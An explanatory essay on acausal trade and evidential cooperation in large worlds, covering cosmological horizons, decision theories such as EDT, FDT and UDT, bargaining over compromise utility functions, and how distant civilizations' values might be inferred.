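# Modeling distant or merely possible civilizations for acausal trade and cooperation

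## How could civilizations that can never meet cooperate?

Acausal trade and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) are two proposed ways for agents to benefit one another without contact. The agents are usually whole civilizations, so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Each gives up a little of what it wants in order to do something the other values, because it has reason to think the other is doing the same. Neither can check on the other or punish it for cheating.

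Both proposals depend on two claims. The first, from cosmology, is that a very large number of civilizations probably exist. The second, a disputed claim from decision theory (the study of how an agent ought to choose), is that an agent's choice can give it reason to expect a similar choice from someone it cannot influence. Oesterheld (2017) worked out the consequences in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, calling the idea multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), which later writers renamed ECL. Few people specialize in the subject. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where some of the work took place, does not currently count ECL among its priorities, according to its *Overview* of the literature.

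To cooperate with others it cannot observe, a civilization must form some model of what they value and how they make decisions.

### A world too large to cross

The speed of light limits which civilizations can contact each other. On the standard cosmological model, the expansion of space is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the more distant galaxies. Using present-day distances, Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal sent now can reach only galaxies within 16.5 billion light-years, and could get a reply only from within half that distance. Astronomers can see much further, out to what is now 46.4 billion light-years, because the light they receive set out long ago, when everything was closer together. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies now visible are still within humanity's reach.

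Two civilizations that exist today more than 16.5 billion light-years apart are therefore causally disconnected, meaning that they cannot affect each other or exchange signals, now or later. If they are more than 62.9 billion light-years apart, no signal could connect them however early it was sent, because light cannot travel farther than that between the Big Bang and the infinite future. Ord warns that all these figures assume the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. Davis (2025), in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, mentions hints from two kinds of distance measurement that dark energy, or whatever drives the acceleration, may vary over time. If the acceleration stopped for good, the 16.5-billion-light-year horizon would disappear.

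We can only infer what lies beyond these limits. Ord reports that cosmologists generally believe the pattern of galaxies continues outside the visible region much as it does inside. The universe may be finite, wrapping around on itself like the surface of a sphere, but the evidence suggests that it would still be much larger than the regions just described.

The physicists Garriga and Vilenkin (2001) go further in *Many worlds in one*. They argue from inflation, the hypothesis that space expanded extremely rapidly at the start, that there is generically an infinite region containing infinitely many volumes the size of the observable universe. They also argue that only a finite number of different histories can unfold inside one such volume. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2003), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, conclude that if the volumes develop independently and every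 possible history has some chance of occurring in each, then with probability 1 every possible history occurs infinitely often. Earth's history is evidently possible, so it would recur too, along with exact duplicates of everyone in it and every possible variation on them.

Measurements have not settled whether space is infinite. In the simplest geometries, a closed universe, one with positive curvature, is finite, and a flat or open one is infinite. Data from the Planck satellite alone once hinted at a closed universe, but more recent data mildly favor an open one. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) combined each of three supernova catalogues with the same survey of galaxy distances. It obtained values of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.26 for the curvature parameter, where zero means flat and a positive number means open. Each value is about two standard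 deviations from zero. This evidence is weak, especially because the three estimates share a galaxy survey and one of them turned slightly negative when the nearer supernovae were left out. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) puts the parameter at 0.051 ± 0.032, which is compatible with flat space.

ECL requires a large, though not necessarily infinite, world, meaning a universe or multiverse big enough to hold very many civilizations, most of them forever out of one another's reach. Oesterheld points out that several independent theories would each imply such a world. Space might be infinite, the universe might go through endless cycles of expansion and collapse, or it might constantly divide into branches that all exist, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He also argues that someone who gives even odds to the existence of other civilizations should still focus mostly on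 the case where they exist, because their choice would then go along with many similar choices elsewhere and so matter far more. This argument fails for some values. For example, someone who cares about average welfare across the whole multiverse has more influence if the world is small.

### Hofstadter's donation game

The decision-theoretic half of the argument goes back to a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in *Scientific American* in 1983. In Oesterheld's version, Hofstadter sends the same letter to 20 people and asks each to reply with C, for cooperate, or D, for defect, without consulting the rest. Answering C raises every other player's payoff by $2, while answering D raises the player's own payoff by $5. Each player cares only about their own bank balance, and Hofstadter tells them in the letter that they all reason in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

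If k of the other 19 players cooperate, a cooperator receives 2k dollars and a defector receives 2k + 5. If all 20 cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. If all defect, each gets $5. Someone who defects while everybody else cooperates gets $43, and someone who cooperates alone gets nothing.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent ranks its options by what they would cause. Its letter to Hofstadter has no effect on the other 19 letters, so k is fixed, and defecting pays $5 more whatever k is. Twenty causal agents would therefore all defect and collect $5 each, when they could have had $38 each by all cooperating.

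Oesterheld then supposes that the other 19 players are exact copies of you, down to the atom, deciding in exactly the same circumstances. You still have no causal influence over them, and for any fixed k you would still do better to defect. But if the copies decide deterministically, they will all write whatever you write, so the $43 and $0 outcomes cannot happen. The argument for defection compares cooperating and defecting while holding the other replies fixed, but with such copies, no two possible situations differ only in your reply. Either all 20 players write C or all 20 write D, and you get $33 more if they all write C.

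Hofstadter calls this kind of reasoning superrationality, which means choosing on the assumption that similar reasoners will make the same choice. He compares it to arithmetic. Pupils who divide 507 by 13 work out the answer rather than choose it, and each can be confident that the others will also get 39.

When Hofstadter ran a game of this type with 20 of his friends, 14 defected and six cooperated. Several of the six had reasons unrelated to the argument. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Oesterheld cautiously takes this as a sign that people do not reason superrationally in such games, even if they sometimes make the superrational choice.

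### Decision theories that allow cooperation

Several rivals to CDT lead to cooperation among copies, for different reasons. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected payoff, counting whatever the act would indicate about the rest of the world. Among copies, it expects $38 if it chooses C and $5 if it chooses D. Among players who are merely similar, it cooperates if choosing C raises the number of other cooperators it expects by more than 2.5, since each one adds $2 to its payoff and choosing C forgoes $5.

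In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. They illustrate the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, even though the calculators don't affect each other. An FDT agent playing against its copy likewise regards both as running the same calculation. It considers what would happen if that calculation output "defect" or "cooperate", and it cooperates.

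EDT and FDT agents can act differently when a correlation doesn't come from shared reasoning. In the smoking lesion problem, a hypothetical lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it will get cancer. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion contains no copy or prediction of its reasoning. Similarly, an EDT agent can consider any correlation with distant civilizations, while an FDT agent can consider only the part that comes from both sides running the same or closely related reasoning.

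Updateless decision theory (UDT) adds the idea of deciding in advance how to respond to new information. In Oesterheld's story, a player is about to post a C, for "cooperate", when a postal worker who can predict the replies almost perfectly says that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The player's own choice is now almost no new evidence about what the others will do, so the evidential case for cooperating is gone. But the news was bad largely because every player heard similar news and reacted to it in the same way. They would all have done better if they had decided beforehand to ignore the postal worker.

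An updateless agent behaves as if it had done so, following the policy that looked best before the information came in. The standard illustration is a coin toss run by a perfect predictor. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so the updateless agent pays even after seeing tails. Most people find this harder to accept than cooperating with a copy.

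The postal worker example also helps explain why Oesterheld applies superrationality to distant civilizations but expects little from it on Earth. People usually know a good deal about those they deal with, and this knowledge far outweighs any evidence their own choice might give about what the others will do. We have no such knowledge of how civilizations beyond the horizon behave, so our own choice matters more as evidence.

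An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can cooperate in some cases by committing in advance. If it learns today that someone will copy it tonight and make the copies play tomorrow, it has good reason to commit now to cooperating, because the copies will inherit the commitment. This doesn't work with civilizations that already exist and don't derive from the agent's future self. Cooperating with them requires a decision theory that takes correlation into account even without causation. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) notes that some nonstandard versions of CDT also do this.

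### From players to civilizations

Oesterheld's central claim is that civilizations in a large world are in much the same position as the 20 players. They want different things, as the players want money in different accounts. They cannot influence one another's decisions, but some of them reason similarly enough that their decisions correlate. Sometimes one can do a lot for the values of others while giving up little by its own. The analogy also requires that civilizations care about what happens far away, since one that cared only about its own neighborhood would gain nothing from a favor done elsewhere.

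His example is an agent whose only aim is to reduce involuntary suffering, in a place where very little suffering remains. It can use its resources to remove the last traces, which gains 1 unit by its own values, or to build a society whose members live happily, make art and do science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. If the agent considers this choice by itself, it will remove the remaining suffering.

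Elsewhere, though, an agent that values art and an interesting world has run into the same diminishing returns. Its world already contains nearly everything interesting that it could, but it is also full of wars, loneliness and wild animal suffering that nobody has dealt with. The agent could relieve much of this misery with little sacrifice. If it reasons as the suffering reducer does, then the suffering reducer's decision to be generous is evidence that this agent will be generous too.

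Suppose there are a thousand civilizations of each kind and they all make the same choice. Each can produce either 1 unit for its own values or 100 for the other kind's. If they all serve themselves, the suffering reducers get 1,000 units. If they all help the other kind, the suffering reducers get 100,000 units from the art lovers instead, and the art lovers gain equally. Each kind can see that it comes out ahead without comparing its units with the other's. Dividing the gains fairly would require some such comparison, which Oesterheld concedes is difficult.

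Treutlein describes the situation as a collective prisoner's dilemma in which nobody can communicate or enforce an agreement. His formal model makes clear that trade requires civilizations with different values, which is easy to miss in the story of the copies. If every civilization had the same values, each would already be doing what the others wanted. ECL therefore needs partners who make decisions in similar ways but want different things, and it is an open question how often both are true.

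Cooperators also have to decide how much to help one another. Oesterheld recommends that each pursue a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of all the cooperators' values, in its own part of the world. Treutlein proves that they must all use the same weighted sum to reach an outcome in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

### Predicting a partner or resembling one

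People often confuse acausal trade with ECL because both aim at the same result, but they rely on different links between the parties. In acausal trade, each side predicts the other. The traders can have quite different minds, as long as each has a good enough model of the other, for instance from knowing its source code. Each adopts the policy of cooperating if and only if the other does. Neither then has an incentive to cheat, because a partner who can predict the cheating will withhold cooperation. But since what each trader does depends on what the other will do, their attempts to predict each other could loop forever.

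A civilization using ECL treats its own choice as evidence of what many others will choose, because they make decisions in a similar way, so it doesn't need to predict any particular partner. Oesterheld suggests that superrationality is a special case of acausal trade in which decisions are correlated without explicit mutual modeling. He thinks this makes superrationality much easier to apply, and that humans can already act on it, whereas writers on acausal trade usually have superintelligent AI systems in mind.

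Acausal trade and ECL also differ over whom to help. An acausal trader has no reason to benefit a partner that can do nothing for it, but a civilization practicing ECL may well have a reason to help such a stranger if the stranger is superrational. Its decision to help is also evidence about the decisions of others, including some that can benefit it but that it has no way of helping.

### Philosophers who reject the starting point

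Someone who accepts standard causal decision theory, as many philosophers do, won't be persuaded by any of this. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. An evidential agent takes only the closed box and expects $990,000. A causal agent reasons that the contents can no longer change, takes both boxes, and usually gets $1,000. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, so an agent who takes both boxes will, if consistent, also defect against a copy of itself.

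In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question about Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned toward taking both boxes, and 31% accepted or leaned toward taking one. Most of the rest gave some other answer. In an earlier survey that Oesterheld cites, specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favor taking both.

Two-boxers know that one-boxers end up richer. They reply that the predictor is paying people to be irrational, and that one can rig a problem to favor any rule. A predictor could just as well reward people who always pick the alphabetically first option. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's problem is different because its predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, however the agent decides, and anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

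No experiment can decide between them. If someone cooperates with an exact copy and gets the larger payoff, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy was going to cooperate anyway and that defecting would have earned more. Oesterheld finds the case against causal decision theory much stronger, but grants that superrationality is untestable for this reason, both on Earth and across a multiverse.

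## What must each side know about the other?

In Hofstadter's donation game, every player knows how to help the others, because they all want money. A civilization doesn't know how to help civilizations beyond its horizon. To cooperate with them, it needs some idea of what they value, what resources they have, whether they care about events outside their own region, whether others can help them, and how they make decisions.

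### Which civilizations can take part

Oesterheld lists five conditions that a civilization must meet, besides deciding in a similar way, before others have a reason to help it. First, it must care how the world turns out, not only about its own conduct or state of mind. Someone who cares only about never lying gains nothing from events elsewhere. But few people care only about such things. Many who refuse to lie also dislike it when others lie, and a distant civilization could serve that preference by making its own society more honest. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, only 24% called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, yet 68% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five.

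A civilization must also care about what happens in regions where other cooperators live. It does not need to know that those regions exist, because others can serve its values there anyway.

Each side must be able to learn the other's values in enough detail to act on them, but it doesn't need a complete description. People help one another without being able to fully describe even their own values. It is harder to explain how anyone could learn the values of a civilization they will never observe.

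Others must also be able to do something that the civilization values. Oesterheld imagines a distant species called the Namuhs, who have art, trade, humor and advanced research on decision theory. They would be excellent partners, except that they care only about Namuhs. They are indifferent even to simulated Namuhs, and real ones could not survive under our laws of physics, so nothing we do could matter to them. If the Namuhs instead cared about all conscious beings but believed that very few species were conscious, we could still benefit them, provided that humans or some other species on Earth met their standard.

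Oesterheld's advanced math maximizers are hard to help for a different reason. They want interesting mathematical knowledge, and they are better at finding it than anyone else in the multiverse. Once one of them knows a result, a second discovery of it elsewhere adds nothing. Oesterheld gave the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of something they would dearly like to see proved or disproved. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof on November 20, 2026, having found it with the AI model Claude. This probably doesn't help the math maximizers, who would likely have a proof already.

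Finally, trade must leave both sides better off. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a queen who wants only paperclips rules one universe, and a king who wants only staples rules another. Each has 100 tons of steel. Every ton the queen makes into staples is a ton she can't make into paperclips, and the king faces the same tradeoff in reverse, so they gain nothing by helping each other. If each got more efficient with practice, splitting the steel between the two products would make both worse off. The suffering reducer and the art lover could trade because, unlike the monarchs, they had little left to gain from pursuing their own aims. Oesterheld expects pure conflicts like the monarchs' to be rare, since most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible. Still, a civilization needs to know both what its partners want and how quickly their returns diminish.

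### Setting the weights of the compromise

Suppose a civilization has identified its partners and their values. It still has to decide how much each of them should count. The compromise utility function has the form

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

where each u is one cooperator's utility function and each λ is a weight of zero or more. This form follows from a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Assume that whenever every cooperator likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. Then the compromise must be equivalent to a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and even allows a civilization to put all the weight on itself.

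Oesterheld argues that favoring oneself wastes some of the gains from cooperation. Suppose two cooperators can each keep 100 units or give the other 105. If each weights its own values 10% more heavily than the other's, both keep the 100, though each would have received 105 had they weighted both sets of values equally. He is fairly confident that every biased compromise wastes gains in this way, but he has no general proof.

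Equal weights are hard to define, however, because utility has no natural scale. Multiplying all of a civilization's utilities by 100 changes none of its choices but gives it 100 times as much influence on the sum. One remedy is to score everyone's worst outcome as 0 and best as 1. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who made this bargain with a beggar would spend half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and get little in return, so she would do better to refuse.

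He prefers weights that give every cooperator the same expected gain, perhaps adjusted for the resources each brings. Comparing gains still requires a common scale, but with these weights an error in the scale only divides the gains unevenly, and everyone still benefits. To set the weights, a civilization must estimate what its partners could achieve on their own, which is one reason it needs to know about their resources.

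The weights also depend on when the parties settle them. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a distant machine will produce either strawberry or vanilla cake. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the reverse preference. Each can send itself one cake or send the other 1.2 cakes. If they decide before learning the flavor, they should agree that whoever prefers the flavor gets all the cake. With both flavors equally likely, each expects 2.2 units of utility, compared with 1.5 if they keep their own cakes. If they learn that the flavor is vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing from the deal and would like to withdraw. Oesterheld therefore recommends deciding updatelessly, using the weights that looked best beforehand.

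### Bargaining without negotiations

Treutlein objects to fixing the weights by any general rule for rescaling utilities. One such rule, which Oesterheld had considered promising, makes everyone's utilities vary equally across the possible outcomes. In Treutlein's counterexample, two players would each get 0 by acting alone, but the rule selects an outcome worth −1 to one and 3 to the other, so the first player has no reason to take part. Treutlein suggests choosing an outcome that benefits everyone and working out the weights from that.

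This makes ECL a bargaining problem, even though the parties never negotiate. A bargaining problem consists of the parties, the combinations of payoffs they could jointly produce, and a disagreement point, which is what each would get without a deal. In his example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility rises by 1 for each unit either of them spends on her values. Bob's utility has diminishing returns, so x units spent on his values in one place give him √(2x). If each spends only on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16.

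The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Here Alice and Bob would each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's. Alice's utility rises to about 11.3 and Bob's to about 3.84. Bob gains even though he spends most of his resources on Alice's values, because the first units Alice spends on his values in her region are worth more to him than the last units he would have spent on them at home.

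Civilizations that cannot communicate would all have to settle on the same bargaining solution. Treutlein thinks Nash's could be a focal point, an option that people choose independently because it stands out. It is simple, and it is the only solution that leaves no gains unused, does not depend on how each party scales its utility, treats the parties alike, and stays the same if some of them renegotiate their shares while the others' payoffs stay fixed. He also found more than ten times as many papers about it as about its main rival, though he admits this may be because Nash was famous and published first. All of these papers come from one planet, so their number is weak evidence about which solution other civilizations would choose.

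Even if every civilization used Nash's solution, they could choose different disagreement points, meaning the outcome if there is no deal. The obvious choice is that each civilization pursues its own values. But a civilization could get a better bargain by planning to do something more harmful to the others if there were no deal. Treutlein doubts that such threats matter for ECL, in which nobody makes threats, but he leaves the question open.

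Some parties may also do better by making a smaller deal among themselves. In one of his cases, Nash's solution gives three civilizations 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67 units. The first two could leave out the third, which contributes little, and get 5 each. In another case, two civilizations pursue their own goals in ways that happen to benefit a third. Without cooperation, the payoffs are 5, 5 and 15. If the first two switch to pursuing a goal they share, they get 8 each and the third drops to 5. No deal can give the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, so every deal leaves someone with a reason to reject it. A civilization therefore needs to know something about the deals its partners could make with one another.

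### Dependency equilibria

Since no one can enforce the bargain, each party must have its own reason to keep to it. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no one could do better by changing their own action while everyone else's stayed the same. In Treutlein's model, if a civilization's payoff is the sum of what each region provides, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pursue their own values.

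He turns instead to the dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It starts from shared beliefs about how likely each combination of actions is. These beliefs determine each party's expected payoff given each action open to it, calculated as an evidential agent would. The beliefs form a dependency equilibrium if every action with a positive probability has an expected payoff at least as high as any of that party's alternatives. The expected payoff is undefined for actions with probability zero, so Spohn considers beliefs that give every action a small chance and lets those chances shrink.

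Suppose there are two kinds of civilization, any other civilization is equally likely to be of either kind, and all civilizations make the same choice between acting selfishly and cooperating. A selfish civilization produces 3 units for every civilization of its own kind, including itself, and nothing for the other kind. A cooperative one produces 2 units for every civilization of either kind. With only one other civilization, cooperating yields 2 + 2 = 4 units for each. Acting selfishly yields 3, plus an even chance of another 3, for an expected 4.5, so it is the better choice even though the two choices are perfectly correlated. With ten others, cooperating yields 2 + 10 × 2 = 22, and acting selfishly yields an expected 3 + 10 × 1.5 = 18. Cooperating is better once there are at least three others, because the 1 unit a civilization gives up by producing less for itself matters less as the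 number of possible helpers grows.

Treutlein proves that any definite plan is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every party at least as well off as in some Nash equilibrium. So Nash's bargaining solution qualifies when the disagreement point is for everyone to pursue their own values. Many other deals also qualify, as does universal selfishness. Evidential reasoning is therefore compatible with cooperation, but something else has to determine which of these outcomes the parties should expect. The model also assumes that the parties all hold the same beliefs about one another's actions, which Treutlein considers too strong unless something like repeated contact or mutual simulation brings their beliefs into line.

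### How uncertainty reduces the gains

In practice, a civilization doesn't know which others exist or what they want. Treutlein assigns each civilization a type, which covers both its values and its circumstances, including what it can do for others. A civilization knows its own type and has only probabilities for the rest. If there are n civilizations, one of type t can expect

EU(t) = u(t→t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′→t)

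Here u(t′→t) is the utility that a civilization of type t′ provides to one of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that a civilization of type t assigns to any other civilization's being of type t′. The sum runs over all types. The first term is the utility the civilization provides to itself, which in a large world is negligible next to the rest.

A type gains from a deal if the extra help it expects from other types outweighs what it loses when its own members stop serving only themselves. Both amounts depend on how common it believes the types to be. It should also expect less from a potential partner that can do little for others or is unlikely to decide in a similar way. Treutlein shows that doubts about how a partner decides have the same effect as believing that the partner's type is rarer.

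He works out the effect for two types that are equally common overall, where each may suspect that others are mostly like itself. In one version, utility rises with the square root of the resources spent. In the other it rises with their logarithm, and each civilization has a billion units to spend. His formulas give these gains, compared with everyone pursuing only their own values:

| Believed chance that another civilization is of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
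|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

The square-root gains shrink for two reasons. In the last row, a civilization expects only a tenth of the others to be of the other type. Those others think its type is equally rare, so each provides it with only 11% of the utility it could. With logarithmic returns, most of the utility comes from a small part of the resources. A civilization that spends a tenth of its billion units on the other type still provides 89% of the utility that the whole billion would. The benefits of trade under uncertainty therefore depend heavily on how quickly returns diminish, and nobody knows how quickly they diminish for distant civilizations.

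### Is ignorance of their values fatal?

Suppose a civilization loses 1 unit of value by helping its partner. The partner gains 100 units if the civilization has guessed the partner's values correctly, and nothing otherwise. Two civilizations face this choice, and their decisions are fully correlated. If each guess has probability q of being right, each civilization expects to gain 100q − 1 units when both help. This expected gain is positive if q is greater than 1%, and it is 4 units if q is 5%.

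Weaker correlation raises the threshold somewhat. If each civilization is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, its decision to help raises the chance of receiving help from 20% to 80%. By Oesterheld's formula, q must then exceed 1 ÷ (0.6 × 100), or about 1.7%. Harmful mistakes can raise the threshold more. If the choices are fully correlated but a wrong guess harms the partner by 10 units, q must exceed 10%.

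A civilization's return depends on how well its partner guesses its values. If it has a 5% chance of guessing its partner's values correctly, but its partner has only a 0.5% chance of guessing its own, it spends 1 unit and expects half a unit back. Its own skill at guessing is a reason to expect a good return only if its partner is likely to be about as skilled. When there are many partners, it can serve values that enough of them hold without identifying the values of any particular partner.

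Oesterheld considers the objection that we will never be sure enough how common other value systems are, so in practice we should pursue only our own. He replies that some forms of help don't require this knowledge yet. A civilization can study the question, or try to ensure that its successors, including advanced AI systems, will cooperate once they know more. This part of the reply works only if someone will eventually be able to learn how common other value systems are.

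His main reply is that we don't know how common our own values are either. If everyone on Earth agreed, we might reasonably give little weight to any other specific set of values. But people disagree a great deal, and whatever a person values, other views are probably about as common. So nobody has grounds to assume that their own values are the most common in the universe.

This answers the objection as stated, but we also know our own values much better than an alien's, so resources spent on ours are more likely to do some good by the standard we intended. Oesterheld accepts this in another part of the paper, where he says that a value system may deserve a high weight but still have little influence on decisions if its content is very uncertain. His reply is therefore most convincing for the values of other people on Earth, which we understand fairly well, though it still assumes that such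 values are also found elsewhere.

The case for helping civilizations with unfamiliar values depends on how much more good a civilization can do for others than for itself. The ratio of 100 to 1 is an assumption from a thought experiment. If helping did only twice as much good as the helper gave up, guesses about what others value would have to be right more than half the time, even if the civilizations' decisions were fully correlated and wrong guesses did no harm.

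A civilization can improve the odds by serving concerns that many others are likely to share, such as welfare or justice, rather than those peculiar to a few. Oesterheld favors this approach but notes that a civilization that cares only about its own unusual concerns would have no reason to join in, because it would lose if everyone moved resources toward the shared ones.

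## How could anyone learn what unseen civilizations value?

We will never observe a civilization beyond the horizon, so we can only infer its values from what we can observe. Oesterheld describes two ways to do this. One is to treat people on Earth as a sample, especially people who accept superrationality. The other is to study the processes that give civilizations their values, such as biological and cultural evolution, and work out what those processes would produce elsewhere.

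Oesterheld thinks the second method would be enough in principle but is probably too difficult in practice, so he suggests combining the two. We could start with a value that humans hold and ask whether evolution tends to favor it. If so, it is probably common elsewhere, but if it arose by accident, it is probably rare. However, people can easily invent an evolutionary story for whatever they already value. This method also cannot find values that no human has ever held, and he says that someone would need to find a way to think of those too.

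### Humans as a sample

ECL depends on what people want for places far away, which Oesterheld calls their far values. Almost nobody has studied how people care about alien civilizations, so he relies on construal level theory, the psychological theory that people think in similar, abstract ways about anything distant in space, time or social relations. If the theory is right, people's attitudes toward a society decades from now are some guide to their attitudes toward one in another galaxy.

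His main evidence comes from eight studies with 595 participants, reported in *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013). Participants imagined society in 2050 after a particular change. In the first three studies, the world had limited climate change, relaxed its abortion laws or legalized marijuana. In the other five, various religious groups had become more powerful. Participants rated how the future society would differ from today's in its problems, its development, and people's character and values. The researchers then examined which of these expectations were associated with support for the change today.

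Participants' predictions were mixed. For example, they expected people in a more atheist society to be less friendly but more competent. The only expectation that reliably predicted support for a change was that it would make people more caring and moral. Expected effects on competence, social problems or technology mattered less, and in some cases not at all. If distant civilizations resemble us in this way, we could benefit them by making our own society kinder, even where a utilitarian would spend the resources on something else.

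Oesterheld treats these results as an illustration and doesn't think anyone should act on them yet. The researchers didn't ask how happy people would be in each future, so participants may have valued kindness mainly as a sign of happiness. People also disagree about what kindness requires, as a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim probably would. The studies averaged only about 74 participants each, and the results don't show which attitude came first. For example, someone who already wants to legalize marijuana may expect good things of a society that has done it.

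Oesterheld cites four other papers with similar findings on other policies, but Bain is an author of three of them. More recent work is related but doesn't repeat the original test. *What could be?* (2025), a study of imagined utopias, suggests that people may be more likely to support change when the ideal society they imagine benefits the greater good and not only themselves. *Lay people expect social modernization will bring more societal well-being* (2024) reports earlier findings that people expect their societies to become more competent but less warm and moral, which means they expect a decline in the quality that best predicted support in Bain's studies.

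### People who already reason superrationally

Distant cooperators may differ from the average member of their civilization, so Oesterheld would also like to know what superrational humans value. There are too few of them to survey, so he looks instead at groups that might be sympathetic to superrationality. Philosophers' answers to Newcomb's problem barely predict their other views. The largest correlation he reports is 0.15, which would explain about 2% of the variation.

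He finds a clearer pattern on LessWrong, an online forum whose members developed updateless decision theory. In surveys from 2012 and 2013, one-boxers there outnumbered two-boxers by about ten to one. Members were also overwhelmingly liberal and cared more about animals than most people in Western countries do. But they had read many of the same essays and argued with one another for years, so their shared values could be an accident of how one community formed.

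Early supporters of an idea are often unusual, too. Oesterheld compares them to computer users in 1970, who had technical skills that few of today's users need. If superrationality became popular, its supporters might be much more like everyone else.

### What evolution might favor

According to Oesterheld, almost everyone in the multiverse either evolved or descends from someone who did. He is reasonably confident that many of them care about the preferences of at least some others, such as those who can return a favor, because evolution can select for reciprocity. He is also sure that they care less than we do about the Bible or the United States. Even where such attachments exist, they may cancel out, because any given religion or nation also has many people who dislike it.

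Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph, divides human morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Oesterheld argues that the last three are poor guides to what we could do for others. A distant people may well value loyalty to their own groups, but we can't serve that loyalty from here. He prefers care and fairness, though fairness has a similar problem because people disagree about what is fair. A progressive may think large differences in wealth are unfair, while a libertarian thinks it unfair to redistribute wealth.

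*Moral public goods are a big deal*, by the research group Forethought, uses a stylized example to show how valuable shared concerns could be. Each person can fund either something that only they value or something that everyone values. If everyone funds their own private good, each gets 1 unit of utility, but if they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets 1,000. The agreement helps only if people have both kinds of goals, since people with only shared goals would fund the shared good anyway.

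All this evidence comes from one planet. People hold many different moral views, but they share one biology and, increasingly, one culture, so we can't tell how many shared human values would also appear in a species that evolved separately. This is less of a problem for the argument about reciprocity, because helping those who help you can be an advantage in evolution generally. But we can learn little from that argument about what other civilizations would want as a favor.

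### If a guess is slightly wrong

A civilization could get most of another's values right and still be no help to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, meaning that a future missing even one of them could be worth almost nothing to us. His example is a mind with nearly all our values but no sense of boredom, which might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

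Oesterheld agrees that human values are fragile, but thinks Yudkowsky overstates how fragile. In his view, endless repetition of a happy experience would be dull but still far better than a world full of suffering. He admits that he may think so because he cares mostly about welfare, and that others might judge differently. He also expects far values to be less fragile than everyday ones, because people thinking abstractly about something focus on its main features.

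Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that must acquire the values of one particular species. A civilization practicing ECL has an easier task, since it only has to benefit enough cooperators, whoever they are. How much easier depends on how civilizations' values are distributed. Oesterheld compares two possibilities, picturing values as points on a map where similar values lie close together. If civilizations' values form small clusters with empty space between them, a guess that just misses a cluster helps nobody. If they fill a compact region, a near miss helps a slightly different civilization from the one intended.

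The two maps can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose again that each civilization gives up 1 unit to help, that a successful guess is worth 100 units, and that all civilizations choose alike and guess equally well. If only exact guesses help and 0.5% of guesses are exact, each civilization expects half a unit back, which is less than it gives up. If close guesses help other cooperators just as much and 20% of guesses are at least close, it expects 20 units back.

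Oesterheld says his maps of values have no factual basis, and existing maps cover only humans. The best known, the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, places societies on two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Oesterheld expects a more detailed map to show clusters around religions, nations and political camps. For example, many people follow the moral teachings of the Bible or the Quran, but few combine the two.

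However, he thinks some of these gaps are historical accidents. In another history, the Bible might have included a command to fast during Ramadan. If the world is large enough to contain all such variations, civilizations elsewhere would fill many of the gaps.

This is a good reason to expect a compact region for values that people could easily have combined differently. It is less convincing for values that depend on how a species lives or reproduces, since some combinations might rarely survive. An infinite world would contain every possible value system somewhere, but we still wouldn't know which map is right. A near miss is worth much only if the values it serves are reasonably common.

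### A science of civilizations

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposes a more systematic approach in *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*. He imagines that humanity has spread across many galaxies and developed a science of how civilizations change, which predicts the values and forms of government they end up with. He calls it psychohistory, after the fictional science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories.

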